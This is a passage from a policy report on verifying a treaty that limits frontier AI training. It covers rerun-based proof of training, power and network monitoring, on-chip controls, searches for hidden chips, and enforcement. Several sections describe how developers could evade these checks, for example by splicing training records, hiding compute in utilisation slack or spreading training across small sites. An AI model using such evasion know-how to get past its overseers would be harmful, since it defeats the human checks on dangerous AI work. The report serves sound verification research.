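4. The inspectors pick some pairs of consecutive snapshots at random. They repeat the training between each pair and see whether the earlier snapshot turns into the later one.

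The hashes prevent the developer from rewriting the records later, and the reruns test whether the records describe real training. A rerun will seldom match the records exactly, because chips working in parallel can produce slightly different results each time. In the few experiments so far, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

Suppose a run of 10²⁴ FLOP consists of 1,000 segments of 10²¹ FLOP each. If a share f of them is false and the inspectors make n random draws, their chance of finding at least one false segment is

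1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False segments | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Checking 30 segments is enough to catch a developer who fabricated a tenth of the history. It takes 3% of the original compute, which 160 H100s could supply in less than six days.

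A developer can arrange to be in the bottom row by attaching the records from the first half of a permitted training run to the later records of a model whose earlier training was forbidden. Only the segment at the join, where one model suddenly becomes another, would be false. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computing on every segment, as well as rerunning a few segments. For example, inspectors can look for an abrupt jump in the weights or check whether each snapshot has memorized the data it was just trained on.

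The training code could also be fraudulent. For example, it might copy finished weights hidden in the data, and a rerun would reproduce the same weights without exposing the fraud. Inspectors can require the code to have the usual structure of a training program, in which each change to the weights follows from the model's errors. Fixing the order of the data at random also prevents tricks that need a carefully arranged sequence. But this doesn't work for some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates new training data as it learns.

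Nobody has proved that such a set of tests would stop every attack. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in an April 2026 feasibility study and placed proof of training among those that still need research and development. Shavit himself left a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

To check compliance with a rule about what a model can do, inspectors would also have to test the model. A hash can show that the model they are testing is the one the developer trained or put into service, not a weaker substitute. But the test may miss a dangerous ability, and MIRI judged in March 2026 that AI was still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it.

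### Looking for work that nobody declared

Reruns can confirm everything in a declaration without revealing what the developer left out. To find missing work, inspectors can compare how long the chips were running with how long the declared jobs should have taken.

Chips rarely work at full speed, which makes it hard to check what a developer declares. In 30 days, ten thousand H100s can do about 10.4 × 10²⁴ useful operations at 40% of their top speed, but only 7.8 × 10²⁴ at 30%. If a developer with these chips declares a run of 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it may have used inefficient software or hidden up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work. The MIRI draft treaty would ban even a new training run less than half that size. Across different jobs and machines, chips work at anything from less than 1% to around 90% of their top speed. Inspectors who allow for inefficiency will therefore give cheats room to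 hide work, but those who don't will accuse honest developers.

A developer can also exaggerate its declared work to explain the missing hours. It could claim to have run the same job twice, or declare code containing calculations it never carried out. Inspectors would have to search for duplicate jobs and useless steps.

Power meters give inspectors some independent evidence, because a chip's electricity use indicates how hard it is working. The relationship also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. For example, when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Inspectors can also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce.

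Data centres already meter their electricity, and Ansari rates power monitoring as usable today for finding large users. But climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power, and no published study reports how often inspectors relying on power readings alone would mistake such work for AI training. Programs that combine power and network readings have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the programs on operators who disguise their work.

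The remaining error matters more as data centres grow. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the owner may still have the equivalent of 5,000 chips for undeclared work, enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and warn that external measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work. The limits in the MIRI draft leave much less room for error. More precise measurement might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of sensors.

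A network tap copies some of the data that chips exchange. Chips must communicate constantly to train a large model, so a second, undeclared training run should leave traces in the traffic. A tap on the connection between servers might receive 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Tapping the connections between individual chips would reveal more, but these are much faster and often proprietary. Manufacturers would have to redesign them to add taps. The data may also be encrypted, and the inspectors' equipment would then need the keys.

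Even with good samples, inspectors have to work out which program produced them, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They suggest one simple extra check, in which the tap sends a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory and then requests it back. A cluster that returns the data promptly has little memory left for anything else.

### Controls built into the chips

A chip can record its own work more precisely than any outside instrument, if its owner can't alter the record. This requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model, and count the certificates so that the owner couldn't delete one unnoticed.

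Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, a secret key fixed in the hardware at the factory, and counters that track its operations and power use. But engineers designed the counters to help find software faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering when someone is determined to cheat, because the chip's system software can access them.

One alternative would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that circuits this small would lack room for protection against some physical attacks. Another design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a case that destroys its secrets if someone opens it. The case would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.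 Neither design has a working prototype, according to the research Ansari reviews.

The same circuits could enforce an offline licence, a signed permission for a limited amount of computing. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow to perhaps 1% of its normal speed until it received a new one. Licence requests would show inspectors how much each chip was being used, even if the inspectors could not refuse the requests. Intel already sells a service that unlocks features of its processors after purchase, but a licence that can resist tampering by a government with the chip in its laboratory is still a proposal.

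How secure the chips have to be depends on who attacks them. Ansari distinguishes companies, which would mostly look for flaws in software, from well-equipped criminals, who could measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. A government could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive. It could more easily have a secret weakness built into a whole production run. He concludes that treaty hardware needs to show evidence of tampering but doesn't have to make tampering impossible. This evidence is useful only if inspectors later examine enough chips to find it.

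The security record of existing hardware is discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel component that had a high official certification. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Location checks are closer to being ready for use than metering. A server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million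 over several years.

The H100 has most of the parts needed for a location check, and Ansari expects a software version to be feasible in the near term. According to MIRI, the main weakness is that a well-equipped attacker could extract the key and put it in another machine near the server. A location check would help inspectors confirm that declared chips have stayed at their registered locations, but it would not show what the chips are computing.

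In the United States, interest in location checks comes mostly from efforts to stop smuggling. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips that American companies export. A treaty would also have to require checks on chips inside the United States, and China would have to trust the servers that carry out the checks.

### Inspectors and informants

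On-site inspection is the most mature method on Ansari's list. Inspectors can count chips, look for tampering, install cameras and compare a building with its plans. MIRI thinks states could begin almost at once if they agreed on access. But inspections take a lot of labour, and an inspector in a server hall can't see which programs the chips are running. Inspectors would mainly protect the instruments and records that other checks depend on.

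Large AI projects also employ many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees visit an office controlled by the inspectors at regular intervals. If everyone has to go, the employer can't tell who reported something. Employees could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, since they may notice a false statement without knowing about the violation it conceals.

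Money and protection would encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. But a government could restrict a forbidden project to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. It would need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

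Interviews might expose people who would never volunteer information. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors for these interviews, because governments could easily abuse the technology. Intelligence agencies can work without the monitored state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. In an agreement between the United States and China, smaller countries might have to rely on each power's interest in exposing the other.

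### Checking without learning secrets

Inspectors need code, data and weights to rerun training, but these are what a developer most wants to protect. A jointly trusted data centre could allow the check without giving inspectors a copy. The inspecting state would supply and guard the computers, so that it could trust the results. The inspected state would control the surrounding room and everything that left it, including data, storage devices and radio signals. The computers would run the agreed tests and release only the result, such as whether the training run complied.

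Restricting the answers to yes or no lets very little information leak. A thousand such answers contain at most 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of billions of bytes. Nobody could steal a model this way, but 125 bytes would be enough to reveal the location of a military site, so the inspected state would want to know what questions the tests could answer.

Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. He proposes that hardware in the developer's own data centre record hashes while the model trains. The developer would later bring the files that match these hashes to a neutral data centre, where neither side could see the other's secrets.

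OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has already demonstrated a small version of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The parties examined the code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. They used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's owner. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

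No one has yet built a jointly trusted data centre that could withstand those two countries. Each would have to make sure that the other had not hidden anything in the chips, the memory or the software. They could take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and compare the circuits with the published design. But this would be slow and expensive, and the chip's designer would have to disclose valuable secrets.

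### Why research is harder to check than training

The MIRI draft treaty would also ban some research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the treaty's lead author, examines how governments could check compliance with that ban. It cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of hardware, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computing in less than four days. The draft treaty would not monitor so small a cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

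Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important advances show their full benefit only at scale. Researchers would need more chips to confirm these ideas, and inspectors would be more likely to notice them. Monitoring large clusters would therefore slow forbidden research, but people could still collect promising ideas until they were able to test them at scale.

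A ban on research is harder for inspectors to enforce than a limit on the size of training runs. They can compare a run's size with a number in the treaty, but to enforce a research ban they have to judge whether a piece of code contains a forbidden idea. Scher leaves open which ideas a treaty should forbid.

He lists 28 possible measures, including some that would not usually count as verification. Governments could place permanent auditors in AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, although the company might find ways to fool it. Some chips could be restricted to running approved models. Other measures, such as monitoring employees' computers or running sting operations, would give governments a lot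 of power over researchers.

Making the research a crime would discourage most people even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher guesses informally that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of people to watch becomes a worse measure of how much research is being done. Copies of an AI researcher are easier to hide than human researchers, but closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

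### How long would it take to prepare?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives one of the more hopeful estimates. It concludes that states can't verify rules on computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The report makes pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Its plan needs simple monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly trusted data centre for the analysis.

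Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in January 2027, the Oxford plan could be ready around the start of 2032, and on-chip metering between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The Oxford plan avoids the wait for new chips because technicians can attach monitoring devices to the ones already in use.

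Others are more cautious about promising a date. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in all six layers, but expect that cheaters could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. MIRI warns that indirect measurements are hard to protect against deliberate deception, especially as algorithms improve and developers spread training over more sites. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage, who helped write the cautious papers, also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Any date depends heavily on what counts as serious effort. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading hardware design, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for such mechanisms from another funder in 2025.

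A treaty signed before the technology is ready would have to rely on inspectors, informants and coarse measurements of power. The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off unidentifiable clusters. Many data centres doing permitted work could then have to shut down, which would give their owners good reason to pay for better instruments.

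## Could a country hide enough chips to break the treaty?

Inspectors can check only chips that somebody has declared or found. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a hardware treaty into three tasks: making sure monitored facilities do nothing forbidden, getting every new chip into such a facility, and finding existing chips that their owners have not declared. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

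Lower limits would make it more expensive to monitor facilities and track new chips, but inspectors would still know which chips to check. As a last resort, governments could cut the power to a facility or stop production at a factory. They have no such last resort when searching for hidden chips, because they don't know whether any exist. A smaller group of chips also leaves fewer traces. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, Keep the Future Human's and the "Global Compute Pause Button", list no method of finding hidden sites.

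If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would only need to search for chips made before the treaty. The size of that task depends on how many of those chips exist and how many have a known owner and location.

### Counting the world's chips

Epoch AI compiles its public database, *AI Chip Owners*, by starting from the sales of Nvidia and other suppliers, then using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others, including smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

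A million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the data centre with the most computing power in the world, and a site that size would be hard to hide. But 10,000 chips are only 0.05% of the 20.2 million total, so investigators would have to account for 99.95% of all chips to rule out a hidden group that small from sales records alone. The public estimates are far less precise than that, and Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China.

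It is harder to find out where a chip is than who owns it. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by then, or about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same share to the later total of 20.2 million.

The other 85% had faced a limited search, because the researchers had looked only for very large sites, using public documents and commercial satellite pictures. When they extended the search, the share they found rose quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September 2026, across 86 sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* put it at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The project still gives priority to large sites and mostly covers the United States. An intelligence service could also use informants,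 intercepted messages and secret satellites, and treaty inspectors could demand sales records and electricity bills. It is hard to estimate from public information how much more they would find.

### What satellites and power meters can see

Epoch AI's researchers often begin with a clue, such as a news report or a company announcement, and look for building permits once they know of a site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of the area, found a large expanse of newly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

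The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. But the researchers were able to use Huawei's own disclosures, which they would not have for a secret site.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this on Joshua Clymer's single test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. The program detected every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no facility between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true limit could be lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a greater effort might find smaller sites.

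There is also a physical reason to expect a limit in this range, since larger data centres need more distinctive cooling equipment. The last two columns show how long a training run would take at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
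| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10 months | 79 years |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a group of cooling towers beside a building that small looks unusual. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for a hundred H100s is less conspicuous. The chips fit in a 12-metre container, and their cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

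Some large sites are hard to recognise too. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single centre can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because AI chips draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, so a steady load of 10 MW only gives investigators a reason to look more closely. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to visit. There were between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, plus a huge number of supermarkets, cold stores and other businesses with similar loads. Vibration sensors can help confirm a suspicion, especially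 about an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby first.

All these figures are for owners who are not trying to hide their chips. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain.

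As chips improve, more computing power also fits under a fixed limit in megawatts. At Colossus 2, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 4,800 for the older Huawei chips at Horinger. A hidden site with newer chips could therefore do more than twice as much work with the same power.

### How soon a violation becomes too small to see

The MIRI draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that 1,000 H100s could reach in a month. A determined country could very probably hide that many chips, so enforcing the treaty would have to rely on other evidence from the first day.

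A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP looks safer at first. To finish a run of that size in 90 days, a developer would need

10²⁶ ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000 H100s

The original training run needs about three times the smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably detect. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same model threefold each year, 10,000 chips would be enough after about 13 months, or after about 8 months if they cut it sixfold. Even without better algorithms, 10,000 chips could complete the original run in less than ten months.

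Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would keep violations visible for longer. A 90-day run at that size needs about 320,000 H100s, and with a threefold improvement each year, that number would fall to 10,000 in just over three years. A high cap would be easier to enforce against hidden sites, but it would also let everyone build more capable models.

These dates depend on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a factor of 2.8 a year. In the 90-day example, the number of chips needed would fall to 10,000 after about 8 months if the halving time were 5 months, and after about two years if it were 14 months.

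Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether one rate of progress applies to models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they attribute most of the improvement to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute, and they conclude that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. If so, estimates based on the largest models overstate how quickly a small hidden project would catch up. Neither paper measures dangerous abilities directly. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and a model that predicts text slightly better may or may not be much more dangerous.

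The danger also depends on what a hidden project could achieve with its chips. Ten thousand H100s have less than 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Work that takes Colossus 2 a month would take the smaller cluster more than nine years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the cluster could train an equally good model in about one year. So a hidden cluster of this size would be an urgent danger only if a dangerous system needed much less compute than the largest data centres can supply, or if algorithms kept improving quickly during the treaty.

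### Training at many sites

A developer could also divide the chips among sites that are each too small to attract attention. The MIRI draft counts such sites as one cluster if fast links connect them. But newer training methods need much less communication between sites, because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 H100s each could supply the 32,000 chips in the example, and none would need cooling equipment that stood out.

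*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore asks verifiers to rule out large scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. Scattering chips makes training less efficient, and each additional site needs equipment, electricity and maintenance staff. If investigators find one site, its records or staff may lead them to the rest. These risks are considerable for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only ten sites with 100 chips each to finish within a month.

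### Smuggled and home-made chips

China makes far fewer AI chips than American companies buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI says the main constraint is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, compared with closer to 1% without the smuggled memory.

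This comparison is useful for predicting who would win an open race, but much less useful for estimating what a country could hide. The Horinger site alone has eight times the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 10,000 H100-equivalents every eleven hours, so diverting a small share of the chips from a large supply chain would be enough for a violation.

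A treaty would make smuggling harder because inspectors would follow each chip from production to installation and could notice if one went missing. Thieves could still take some in transit, and a small theft would be more valuable if the treaty set lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking stops working. They also don't expect secret factories to make frontier AI chips in the next few years, because the plants are too large and complex. A secret factory might become possible if simpler chips eventually became good enough for a violation, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Monitoring China's existing factories would depend on whether Beijing lets foreign inspectors in.

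### Making the search easier

The case for acting early rests on how quickly the supply of chips is growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continues and owners retire few old chips, about 60% of the computing power that exists a year from now will come from chips not yet sold. Governments that started tracking production today would know where those chips went, instead of having to search for them a year later. Scher and colleagues likewise warn that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and supply bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

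Early tracking would limit how many chips a country could hide and stop it from replacing those that broke down. But the hidden chips could still become more dangerous as algorithms improved. If a fifth of them failed in a year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could train models that would have required 2.4 times the original stock a year earlier.

Lowering the treaty's thresholds as algorithms improved would keep dangerous work illegal and bring smaller declared clusters under inspection. But small buildings would still be hard to recognise from space, and investigators would have thousands more places to check.

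Restricting research would slow the fall in how much compute a violation requires. If algorithms improved at a tenth of the threefold rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, the 13 months in the earlier example would become more than ten years. But even if a ban cut research effort as sharply as Scher guesses, progress might not slow in proportion. A few secret researchers might also find the most useful ideas first.

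Whistleblowers can expose a site that gives off too little heat for a satellite to notice. If each of 300 people who know about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people it falls to 26%, so small projects are harder to expose this way too. Because one method can catch what another misses, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods. They consider finding hidden chips the weakest part of a treaty, but they don't conclude that research should concentrate on it, because progress may come more easily in tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones.

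## What could be done about states that cheat or stay outside?

After investigators find a hidden data centre, someone still has to make its owner switch it off, and the owner may be a government that never joined the treaty. Other governments could respond with anything from a diplomatic question to an air strike. The first two times in the table come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the others are rough estimates.

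| Measure | Who could use it | How quickly it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member | Reply in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | The cheat gains time |
| Challenge inspection | Any member, if the United States and China both approve | Access within 24 hours of approval | Either country blocks it |
| Loss of chips and cloud services | Countries that make chips or rent them out | Cloud services in days, chips over years | The target builds its own supply |
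| Sanctions | Any government, or the UN Security Council | Months to years | The target endures them |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber forces or spies | Days to months, after long preparation | It brings only delay, or a counterattack |
| Military force | A few states with long-range weapons | Hours to days | War |

### Questions and inspections

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspects another member of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The other government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues say even this may be too slow. A developer with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run before the answer was due.

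The suspicious government can also request a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Stopping data from leaving would be harder, since a one-terabyte model can be sent in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, though the chips would probably still be there when the inspectors arrived.

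No member has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. The United States and China could use their vetoes to protect allies as well as themselves. A state outside the treaty does not have to admit inspectors.

### Cutting off chips and trade

A state outside the treaty can weaken it without building a superintelligence. Its companies can undercut competitors that have to pay for inspections, its laboratories can hire researchers from member states, and a member that wants to cheat can secretly move its work there. MIRI therefore proposes that members refuse to sell such a state AI chips or chipmaking machines, stop renting it computing power, and ban imports of its AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research abroad.

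A cloud company can close an account within a day, but a ban on chip sales works slowly because a country keeps the chips it has until they break down or become obsolete. The ban would hold back a country with few chips, but one with 10,000 H100s already has enough for a forbidden training run. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large stocks of chips join.

Broader sanctions take longer still. The Security Council resolution that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent came only after North Korea had left the NPT and tested a bomb. North Korea kept its weapons despite the sanctions. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, perhaps because it had more foreign trade to lose than North Korea. Sanctions against the United States or China would hurt the countries that imposed them, and either the United States or China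 could veto sanctions in the Security Council.

### What American export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to hold back China's AI industry and armed forces. The controls also show how much leverage a chip supplier has.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The conditions for the sales included a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers, tests in the United States and a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

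Beijing then held the purchases back. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reported that officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips and considered requiring every buyer of H200s to buy a share of domestic chips too. Officials also feared hidden weaknesses in the H200s, which have to pass through the United States on their way to China, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A treaty that relied on controls built into American chips would raise the same fear.

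By November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Together they have more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and similar chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter.

The day before, the US Commerce Department had released a rule on data centres in third countries. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold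 is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule counts linked data centres together, much as the MIRI draft does. It can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later begins to serve such customers, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes as new for export controls. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

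With 750 H100s, a company could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 39 days, so the rule could not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's. But it does force data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and treaty inspectors would need the same records. If a centre will not share this information, the authorities presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

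The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without specifying any. The rule may also have made American promises less credible. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Commerce Department claims that its 2023 rules already banned this kind of renting, which surprised many companies. If Washington offered a steady supply of chips in exchange for inspections, Beijing would have reason to wonder how long the offer would last. A threat to withhold chips also gives little leverage over a government that is already refusing them.

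### Protective actions

Under the draft treaty, a member may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The member could attack the project with malware, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

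The attacker must announce its targets and what would make it stop. It must not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues say that arms agreements often leave such threats unspoken. They prefer to spell them out because a clear warning deters better and written conditions make abuse harder.

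A single government would still decide whether its own evidence was good enough. The council's review would do little to restrain the United States or China, since each has a veto. States outside the treaty have promised nothing and might strike back.

The legal basis for using force is also weak. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before one occurs. Treating a training run as an armed attack would go much further. Their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country had nuclear weapons to respond with.

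The draft leaves little time for any of these measures, because the chips would still exist. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using today's AI.

### An alliance against a common danger

MIRI's researchers compare their agreement to a wartime alliance. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists seven alliances between rivals who faced a danger greater than their old quarrel. For example, the Western powers and the Soviet Union allied against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

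MIRI compares the members of a halt to wartime allies, rather than making the more common comparison with the NPT. The NPT makes an exception for the great powers, whereas MIRI wants to stop everyone. MIRI also doubts that deterrence would be enough, because some governments and companies will believe they can win the race whatever the risk. Members would have to make it impossible to build superintelligence, as allies set out to defeat an enemy. That could justify great expense. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual output on the war, and MIRI expects a halt to cost much less.

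MIRI concedes that people may not see the danger as clear, external or beatable. In the summer of 1941, it was clear in London and Moscow that Germany was attacking, but superintelligence does not exist yet, and the companies most likely to build it are in the countries that would have to lead the alliance. A halt might also have to last for decades, while the longest of the seven alliances lasted ten years. If one ally stopped being afraid, the old rivalry would probably return.

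### Deterrence without a treaty

States might also restrain each other without agreeing on anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM is meant to work as follows:

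1. Each state watches its rivals' most advanced AI projects and prepares ways to disrupt them.
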